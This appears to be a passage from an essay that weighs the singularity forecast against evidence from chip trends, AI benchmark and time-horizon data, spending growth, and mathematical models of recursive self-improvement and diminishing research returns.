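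Clock speed followed an S-curve and flattened quickly. But the number of transistors kept rising, and designers used the extra ones to put many processors on a chip and run them side by side. This does little for a program in which each step has to wait for the one before, but it works very well for neural networks, the basis of modern AI. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and a chip can split that work into thousands of independent pieces. For AI, a replacement did arrive in time, although it was a different way of using silicon and not the three-dimensional circuits Kurzweil had in mind.

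Moore himself was often wrong about limits. He once thought one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) was about the smallest feature anyone could print, and later suspected the limit was a quarter of a micron. By 2003 factories were working at less than a tenth of a micron. "No exponential is forever, but we can certainly delay 'forever'," he said that year, according to InternetNews' *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay 'Forever'*. Two years later, in *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore*, he estimated that transistors would approach the size of atoms in another 10 to 20 years.

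Chips are still improving, but each new manufacturing process adds much less than it used to. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025. By the company's own figures, they hold about 15 per cent more transistors in the same area than the previous generation and run 10 to 15 per cent faster on the same power. Transistor density used to double about every two years.

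Chip designers now get much of their growth in computing power by using more silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, the main AI chip of 2025, joins two large chips in one package. It has 208 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in its predecessor, and draws about a kilowatt. Its successor, Rubin, also joins two large chips and began shipping in August 2026, according to HotHardware. Such packages provide more computing power but also cost more.

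Computing power per dollar is therefore a fairer test of Kurzweil's claim. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) that the computation per second a dollar buys on graphics processors had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking from one year, and his fitted formula puts it at about eleven months by 2025. Over twenty years, doubling every two and a half years multiplies computing power per dollar by 256, while doubling every year multiplies it by more than a million. Exponential growth did outlast the technology Kurzweil said it would, but at less than half the pace he predicted.

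### How fast AI has been improving

AI systems have improved much faster than the chips they run on. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixes the scale arbitrarily by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before.

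A rise like this could be a one-time change of pace or the start of runaway growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of progress. A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so the researchers tested how well each curve predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked it against the models released over the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

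On three of the four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so the result doesn't rule them out, but the data could be explained without a hyperbola. The study helps distinguish steady progress from runaway progress, but none of its eight curves has a ceiling, so it did not test the S-curve that Modis would have proposed.

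Later data fit the straight line better. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's newest model a score of 167. The index therefore rose by about 16 points a year between August 2025 and September 2026, close to the rate since 2024, so progress has so far neither levelled off nor sped up again.

Several people had expected AI progress to level off. The psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) had plateaued. He may well have been right, but OpenAI had released a preview of its first reasoning model two months earlier, and progress was already speeding up. This is how Kurzweil says one technology replaces another, and the slow period that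 Modis expects in between did not appear. But this is only one replacement, and another may not be ready when reasoning models reach their limits.

The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three Epoch measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. Developers can therefore train models on huge numbers of such problems, which is much harder to do for work such as legal advice or management. The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests whether models can write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, suggesting no acceleration, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier results, too few to detect a change reliably.

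### What the scores measure

An index of this kind depends on a model of how test-takers answer questions. In the one that Epoch used for its mathematics index, the chance that a system with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the difficulty of the question and $a$ says how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given question by the same factor. This is a sensible way to compare systems that took different tests, but ability has no natural unit, and someone could stretch the scale so that the same results curved upwards or downwards. It makes no sense, then, to ask whether AI ability "really" grows linearly or exponentially without naming a unit that matters outside the test.

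Hours of work are such a unit. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long human experts take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for humans. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

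Time horizons have grown exponentially, from a few minutes for GPT-4 to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's estimates of January 2026. The rate depends on which years are included. The doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Fox gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 7.4 more doublings, which would happen by late 2027 at the fastest of these rates and by early 2030 at the slowest.

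The choice of tasks matters as well. When METR revised its collection in January, adding 73 tasks and removing 15, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The models had not changed. METR believes that the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and the revision alone cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. (It later corrected its statistical method, which lowered the estimates for some recent models by up to 20 per cent.)

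Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of these. The other 26 times are estimates, which is why the estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 ranges from just under three hours to just over twelve. In May 2026 METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

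Fox argues that the slope of the trend matters more than the exact value for any one model, since a twofold error amounts to only one doubling. That is right as long as the errors stay about the same size. But detecting a change in the slope depends on the newest models, which METR can no longer measure well. The chart would therefore not show whether progress on week-long tasks had slowed down or sped up.

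A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a company can hand 12-hour jobs to the model, because it would fail half of them. Horizons measured at an 80 per cent success rate are much shorter. They still grow exponentially, although Fox finds their acceleration since 2024 less clear. METR has also found exponential trends in mathematics, science, computer use and driving, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to software. But most of these tasks come with clear instructions and a definite right answer, and many jobs have neither.

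AI systems have exhausted other tests even faster than METR's. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on FrontierMath's fourth tier, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the set in between, reducing it from 50 problems to 43. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, six months after the best system had scored around half a per cent.

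Scores on a single test can't rise above 100 per cent, so they eventually trace an S-curve. A flat line at the top shows only that the test was too easy, not that AI has reached the plateau Modis predicts. Rapid gains on a test don't prove that progress is running away either. Test designers choose problems just beyond the reach of current systems, so a modest improvement can let a model solve most of them at once, and developers often work on the skills that a well-known test rewards. Surrounding software can also make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation used a setup with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The scores do, however, rule out the view that AI had already reached its ceiling in 2024 or 2025.

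### Growth in computing and spending

Part of this progress came from higher spending. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán, in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), found that the computation used to train the largest models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Chips improved far too slowly to explain this growth. Ben Cottier and colleagues, in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), estimated that the cost of training them had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. At those rates, computation doubles a little over twice a year and cost doubles about 1.3 times, so larger budgets account for more than half of the growth. Cheaper computation and longer training runs account for the rest.

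Reasoning models also raise costs because they use more computation for every answer. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers began to spend more on answers, use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and have models write out their reasoning. Its data can't separate the effects of these changes. Some of the acceleration since 2024 may therefore come from better ideas and some from spending more on each answer.

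Of the inputs to AI growth, money has the clearest limit. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Not all of it is for AI, but most of the increase is. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $7.1 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current US GDP. Investors won't fund that unless AI has begun to earn enormous sums or the whole economy is growing much faster than it is now.

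This is a better version of the S-curve objection than Modis's, because it identifies the resource that will run short and gives a rough date. It doesn't imply that progress would stop. Existing data centres would keep running, and chips would keep getting cheaper, though slowly. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, and AI systems now do some of that research. Nobody knows how fast these improvements would come on a flat budget, because the leading companies have not had one during the period the trends cover.

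## The mathematics of self-improving machines

Once spending on AI levels off, only better ideas can keep progress accelerating, and proponents of the singularity forecast expect machines to supply them. I. J. Good made this argument in a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers set it out as a series of premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), so critics can identify which premise they reject.

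### Good's argument in premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He adds the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster intervenes and neither people nor machines decide to stop.

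He supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Human reproduction isn't, and neither is copying a brain neuron by neuron, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original.

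The third premise comes from Good. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If it is also at least 10 per cent better at designing intelligent machines, it can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. The gains compound, so intelligence passes a hundred times the human level after 49 generations. The process can therefore produce superintelligence even if it eventually stops.

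This reasoning depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate (or larger) increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He acknowledges that it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above ours, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that case intelligence would keep rising but never get more than about 21 per cent above where it started.

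Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can make a huge difference to what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This example covers only one step, but the thesis needs each later step to be as productive as the one before, even after the machines have used up the easiest improvements. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, Thorstad complains, among other things, that Chalmers supports the thesis only briefly. That seems fair, given how much depends on it.

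### Gains that shrink

Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, makes the worry about diminishing returns more precise. Walsh, an AI researcher, expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but doubted that they would run away from us. He points out that a machine could improve itself infinitely often and still hit a limit. If each gain is half the last, he writes, the machine never gets beyond doubling its intelligence:

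$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \dots = 1$$

If each gain is half the previous one, the gains add up to twice the first, so the machine's intelligence approaches a finite limit that depends on the size of the first gain. A machine that first improves by 50 per cent approaches double its original intelligence, and one that first doubles its intelligence approaches triple.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can also add up to infinity. His example is the harmonic series:

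$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots = \infty$$

He is right about the series, but it grows extremely slowly. If the first gain were 10 per cent of human intelligence and later gains shrank in this way, it would take 12,367 generations to double the starting level. At one generation a day, that is 34 years. So shrinking gains can add up without limit, but gains that shrink this way would not produce an explosion unless the generations also became very short.

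Neither man has evidence about which series real machines would follow. Yampolskiy writes that it is "just as possible" that returns won't diminish at all, but he gives no reason for treating the two cases as equally likely.

Walsh also argues that being good at a task is different from being able to improve the way one learns it. He noted that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but that people had made all the improvements to deep learning itself. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several cases where AI has since done such work, including the discovery of a faster way to multiply matrices, the basic operation of neural networks. AI systems also help to write the code for new AI systems. The distinction still matters, because a system that writes code very well might still be poor at coming up with ideas for what code to write.

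### The growth equation

Adding up gains one generation at a time leaves out how long the generations take. Many recent models of self-improvement therefore use an equation that relates the speed of improvement to the level already reached:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is some measure of the machines' capability, $k$ sets the initial speed and $r$ is the returns parameter. Doubling $A$ multiplies the speed by $2^r$. If $r$ is 1, the speed also doubles, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if $r$ is above 1, each takes less time. The proportionality thesis amounts to the claim that $r$ is at least 1.

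If $A$ starts at 1, the solution for any $r$ other than 1 is

$$A = \left[1 + (1-r)kt\right]^{\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

The table gives three cases with $k = 1$ a year.

| Year | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

With $r = 0.5$, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before, but capability still grows 36-fold in ten years. These diminishing returns are much milder than those in Walsh's example. Growth never stops in this equation, whatever the value of $r$, so anyone who expects a ceiling has to add it separately.

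With $r = 1.5$, each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into two years. In general, the mathematical singularity arrives after $1/(k(r-1))$ years, which is ten years for $r = 1.1$ and a hundred for $r = 1.01$.

The threshold at 1 therefore matters less in the short run than one might expect. Only the curve for $r = 1.01$ ever reaches infinity, but after ten years both have risen more than ten thousandfold, to about 13,800 for $r = 0.99$ and about 37,600 for $r = 1.01$.

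Because its feedback term is a power of $A$, the equation also allows nothing between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord considers a slightly different form, $dA/dt = A\log A$, which would apply if, for example, $A$ were the number of artificial researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. $A$ would then grow doubly exponentially but remain finite at every date. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this form because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

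The value of $r$ depends on the scale of measurement, as does the shape of a trend in test scores. A chess player's Elo rating, for example, is essentially the logarithm of a measure of strength based on the odds of winning. If that measure grows exponentially, the rating rises in a straight line, so $r$ is 1 for the measure and 0 for the rating.

Ord shows that a singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. But an infinite value does not always mean unlimited ability. If a system stopped making mistakes, its average time between failures would become infinite, while its percentage of correct answers would only reach 100. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the average time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task that METR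 tests, but it could still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

### Where the returns parameter comes from

Efficiency, in the sense of how much work a system gets out of a given amount of computing, has a clearer unit than intelligence. Several recent models therefore use it for $A$ and derive $r$ from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model,

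$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cL^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $L$ is the number of researchers and $c$ is a constant. The other two symbols stand for the two things that slow research down.

The parameter $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, they make it only 62 per cent faster, because some of them do the same work or spend their time coordinating. The parameter $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time $A$ doubles, the percentage growth rate a team of fixed size can achieve falls by a factor of $2^{\beta}$, which is a 29 per cent drop if $\beta$ is 0.5.

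Technology in this model can't even grow exponentially if the number of researchers stays the same. Jones attributed the steady growth of the modern economy to a rising population, which kept increasing the number of researchers.

If AI does the research, the number of researchers no longer depends on births. The amount of research labour is the computing power available, $C$, multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it, so $L = CA$. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

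$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cC^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If computing power is constant, this is the growth equation with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$, so $r$ is above 1 whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Doubling efficiency doubles the artificial workforce, and growth speeds up if the extra workers contribute more than the increased difficulty takes away.

With $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, $r$ is 1.2, and the percentage growth rate rises by 15 per cent with each doubling of efficiency. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, with $\beta = 0.9$, $r$ is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by 13 per cent with each doubling. Duplication and harder ideas therefore do not rule out an explosion in themselves. Whether they prevent one depends on how large they are, which can only be determined from evidence.

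The derivation assumes that AI can already do all of the research and that more labour of the same quality is enough. Because $A$ measures efficiency, the model describes a growing number of equally clever researchers, and Ord says "labour explosion" would be a more precise name for it. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

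### Real loops take time

In the growth equation, an improvement speeds up research as soon as somebody makes it. Ord argues that this is misleading about when a singularity is possible. A new training method doesn't speed up research until engineers have trained a model with it and started using that model. He calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the generation time.

Generation times vary widely. Ord estimates that it takes decades to replace the technology that prints the most advanced chips, months to improve a model's main training run, and seconds to improve the software that surrounds a model. Forethought studies three loops and expects AI to first take over the software loop, which has the shortest delays.

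Suppose that every loop of self-improvement takes one month. By any given date, the machines have completed a finite number of loops. Each loop adds a finite amount to a finite level of capability, so capability is still finite at that date, however large the gains are. The same is true if the loops get shorter, as long as they never take less than some fixed minimum time.

Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose $r = 1.5$ again, but the machines improve only once a month, by one twelfth of their annual rate at the start of the month. After 24 months, when the continuous equation reaches infinity, the monthly version has reached only 67, but it passes 1,000 in month 28 and a million in month 32. The generation time removes the infinity and delays a millionfold rise by about eight months.

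A singularity requires the time per loop of self-improvement to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many loops take a finite total time. If the loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total is Yampolskiy's harmonic series, which grows without limit, so the machines never complete infinitely many loops. If the loops take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on, the total is about 1.64 years.

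Ord combines these points into a theorem. Let $T_n$ be the time taken by the $n$th loop and $\Delta A_n$ the capability it adds. There is a mathematical singularity if and only if

$$\sum T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum \Delta A_n = \infty$$

A mathematical singularity requires both that infinitely many loops of self-improvement fit into a finite time and that their total gains have no upper limit. Even the shrinking gains Yampolskiy describes will produce a singularity if the loops shorten fast enough.

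Whether a process reaches infinity, which is what the theorem is about, is a poor guide to how fast it grows, though. Ord compares two processes. In the first, the $n$th loop takes $1/n$ of a year and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. In the second, the $n$th loop takes $1/n^{1.01}$ of a year and adds only $1/n$ to $A$. If both start at 1, the first would be much more alarming to live through, because it passes $10^{600}$ in little more than two years, although it never reaches infinity. The second is only at about 70 after fifty years, but it reaches infinity half a century later.

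One might object that AI companies don't work in neat generations, because hundreds of improvements overlap. Ord covers this case with a continuous equation in which the speed of progress depends on capability some time earlier:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A(t-T))$$

If the delay $T$ is a month, progress during this month depends only on last month's levels, which were finite. Capability is therefore finite at the end of this month and, by the same reasoning, at the end of each later month. Even when projects overlap, capability doesn't become infinite in finite time.

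The theorem doesn't prove that a minimum generation time exists, but Ord considers one very likely because each kind of loop seems to include a step that can't be made arbitrarily short. Some loops take only seconds, but he expects these to run out of useful changes quickly if the underlying model stays the same. This is a judgement about engineering, though a much safer one than most claims in this debate, because training a model, running an experiment or making a chip always takes some time.

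### Solomonoff's example

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of shrinking generation times in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and that machines as capable as human engineers take over the design work. After the first doubling the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

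$$2 + 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

After four years the computers are infinitely fast. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speeds don't have to double. Making the $n$th generation $n^2$ times as fast as the first is enough, but $n$ times as fast is too slow.

Solomonoff's example works only if everything in the loop speeds up along with the designers. But engineers who think faster don't speed up the chemical processes and machines needed to build and test a chip. Suppose these steps set a minimum time for each generation. The table shows the speed of the computers, starting from 1.

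| Year | No minimum | Minimum of one month | Minimum of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | no value | 262,144 | 64 |
| 6 | no value | about 1 billion | 256 |
| 10 | no value | about $3 \times 10^{23}$ | 65,536 |

Either minimum turns the singularity into ordinary exponential growth. Speed grows 4,096-fold each year if the minimum is one month and fourfold if it is six months. The fourfold rate is much faster than computers have ever improved but slow enough for people to see what is happening.

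Chalmers combines this speed explosion with Good's intelligence explosion. If each generation is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence become infinite. He doesn't expect this to happen literally, because the laws of physics limit both. The 49 generations needed for a hundredfold rise in intelligence would take about seven and a half years if the minimum generation time were one month, and about 26 years if it were six months. So a forecast of a sudden explosion depends at least as much on the length of the slowest unavoidable step as on how intelligent the machines become.

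### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questions the assumption that more labour of the same quality is enough. In models based on Jones's, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

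He divides research into many tasks that depend on one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of computing power. He holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed.

Efficiency can't produce an explosion alone, because the tasks that only humans can do become a bottleneck. Let $\alpha$ be the share of tasks that AI can do and $\sigma$ a measure, between 0 and 1, of how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research output can't exceed

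$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where $L$ is what the human researchers would produce without AI. Tadepalli's central value for $\sigma$ is 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, output can then rise at most about sixfold. If it can do 90 per cent of them, the limit is about 370-fold. If tasks can't replace one another at all, so that $\sigma$ is 0, the limits are only twofold and tenfold.

Greater capability alone can't produce runaway self-improvement. As AI learns to do more tasks, the same computing power has to be divided among all of them, and the number of artificial researchers doesn't grow. If a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power to do the work of another 1,000, its output can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, even if AI can do nearly every task.

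In the model, efficiency grows in proportion to $A^{\eta}$, where $A$ is the general level of AI technology, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as $A^{-\mu}$. Tadepalli proves that progress keeps accelerating if and only if

$$\lambda\eta > \beta \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

The first condition is about efficiency and the second is about capability. If $\eta$ is 1, the first is $\lambda > \beta$, the same condition that makes $r$ greater than 1 in the model based on Jones's. With $\lambda = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.61$, each doubling of $A$ has to raise efficiency by at least 64 per cent and cut the human-only share by at least 18 per cent.

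Tadepalli rewrites each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1. The efficiency ratio, for example, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. These ratios have the same threshold as the exponent $r$ but are different quantities. He estimates that the capability ratio is well above 1 and the efficiency ratio is almost exactly 1, with wide uncertainty about both.

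In this model, an explosion requires AI both to become cheaper quickly enough and to be able to do enough tasks, so a study that measures only one of these will tend to overstate the chance of an explosion. But AI doesn't have to take over all research. The model always includes some tasks that only humans can do, and an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough.

The model doesn't fully solve the problem of the first-year students, because within each task it still treats a large amount of adequate work as equal to a small amount of excellent work. Tadepalli admits this but considers it easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck. Because time in the model is continuous, the general level of AI technology, $A$, reaches infinity at a finite date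 whenever both conditions hold. A minimum generation time would remove that infinity, as it does in the simpler equation, but progress could still accelerate greatly.

### Growth before the limits

Capability therefore can't become infinite if each loop takes some minimum time. This doesn't refute the singularity forecast, because hardly anyone who makes it expects a literal infinity, but it does undermine any date calculated from when a formula reaches infinity. In the monthly example above, capability at the supposed moment of singularity was 67 times its starting level, and nearly all of the growth was still to come.

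The mathematics also allows a very large and fast rise before other limits take effect. In a scenario Ord describes, AI takes over more and more of the research, which shortens the generation time, and growth is faster than exponential while this lasts. Once the generation time can't get any shorter, growth continues at a constant but very high percentage rate. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off, so the overall path looks like an S-curve with an unusually steep middle.

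He lists many possible ceilings. Silicon chips have limits, and so might neural networks, even if better designs exist. Training data might lack the information needed for some skills. Other limits apply to any intelligence, since even a perfect reasoner has to carry out experiments and can't predict a chaotic system far ahead. An intelligence explosion could stop at any of these ceilings, and the equations don't determine which one.

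A higher ceiling delays the end of exponential growth only a little, and it delays the end of faster-than-exponential growth even less. In the continuous case with $r = 1.5$, capability reaches ten thousand times its starting level after 1.98 years and a million times its starting level about a week later. With monthly loops, that last hundredfold increase takes about two months.

An explosion would also be hard to recognise from early data. Suppose a capability measure grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Ord points out that a steady continuation of this pattern gives roughly $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date. Many people would nevertheless conclude from the early figures that the measure was heading for a singularity. Whether growth has a singularity depends on the whole future course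 of the feedback, so measuring $r$ above or below 1 over a short period is only limited evidence for or against an explosion. Ord suggests that AI companies should report their generation times, which would at least show how much further the loops could shorten.

Progress could become dangerously fast even if the curve kept the same shape. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade would without the speedup.

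## Evidence on diminishing returns in AI research

Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find, which is an empirical question. Economists have measured this rate in fields such as chip-making and drug discovery. Estimates for AI software are newer and much rougher. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and METR published figures from inside the companies that build the leading models.

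### The burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes singularity advocates' claim that machine intelligence will then grow exponentially or faster until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. He calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, and says its advocates therefore need strong evidence for it, beyond showing that such growth is physically possible.

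He thinks Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person falls well short of this. It covers only one step, from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could talk about design skill throughout, but then Turing's machines would need to have been good designers, and they designed nothing. AI systems now do some design work, so someone could repair the example, but it would still cover only the first few steps.

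Thorstad's other target is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes the speed of progress as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

An intelligence explosion needs a sustained period of high optimisation power (the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality) and low recalcitrance (the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence). Thorstad finds that Bostrom's reasons for expecting these conditions are mostly plausible stories about ordinary progress. For example, engineers might quickly improve the first computer emulation of a human brain by simplifying it, but Bostrom concedes that such improvements may soon bring diminishing returns.

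Bostrom also suggests that a machine could gain much by absorbing the Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the library and has made only limited progress with it. This reply is weaker than it looks, because no single person has read the whole library, and language models became useful by training on enormous amounts of text. But text is finite, so the gain from reading it may well be the kind of temporary boost Thorstad has in mind.

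The burden of proof depends on what the claim is compared with. Thorstad notes that a quantity doubling every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. METR's time horizons have doubled every 89 to 196 days, depending on the period, and at those rates would grow a thousandfold in two and a half to five and a half years. Very fast growth has therefore been observed in at least one measure of ability, so sceptics need a reason to expect it to stop. This doesn't show that the trend will last, or that a longer time horizon amounts to more intelligence.

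### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's main reason for expecting diminishing returns is that research resembles fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. He cites drug development, where the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't solve this because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

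The best-known figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. The paper measures research effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, which approximates the number of researchers. Keeping up the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971.

That finding supports Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find, but not his conclusion. Chip density doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. An eighteenfold increase in effort is just over four doublings, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. In Jones's model of research, this ratio is $\lambda/\beta$, and the feedback loop accelerates if the ratio is above 1. The most famous example of diminishing returns is therefore well above that threshold. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion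 to chip density, progress would have sped up enormously.

Denser chips don't automatically lead to the next design, and new chips also need new factories. Chips may also be an unusually favourable case. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors' estimates imply a ratio of only about one third, far too low for a runaway loop. Thorstad acknowledges that some models predicting explosive growth already include diminishing returns, so both sides accept that ideas get harder to find. They disagree about whether AI software is more like chips or the rest of the economy.

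In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attributed the growing difficulty to what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Allen and Greaves believed that human-level AI would require a detailed understanding of how the brain produces thought, and that neuroscience was progressing too slowly and irregularly to provide it on Kurzweil's schedule.

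Kurzweil answered in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain is less complex than it looks, because it repeats the same patterns. He estimated that the part of the genome describing the brain compresses to only about 25 million bytes. He also denied that software progresses slowly, citing a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 43,000 to that speedup, and faster processors a factor of 1,000.

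The genome argument is weak because a short recipe can still be very hard to work out, and the genome needs a living cell to carry out its instructions. But Allen and Greaves were wrong that AI would need a full theory of human thought. Engineers built systems that write, program and prove theorems without one, and they still understand only part of how those systems work. The complexity brake could still slow AI research itself if each improvement makes the next one harder.

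### Bottlenecks, physical limits and scores

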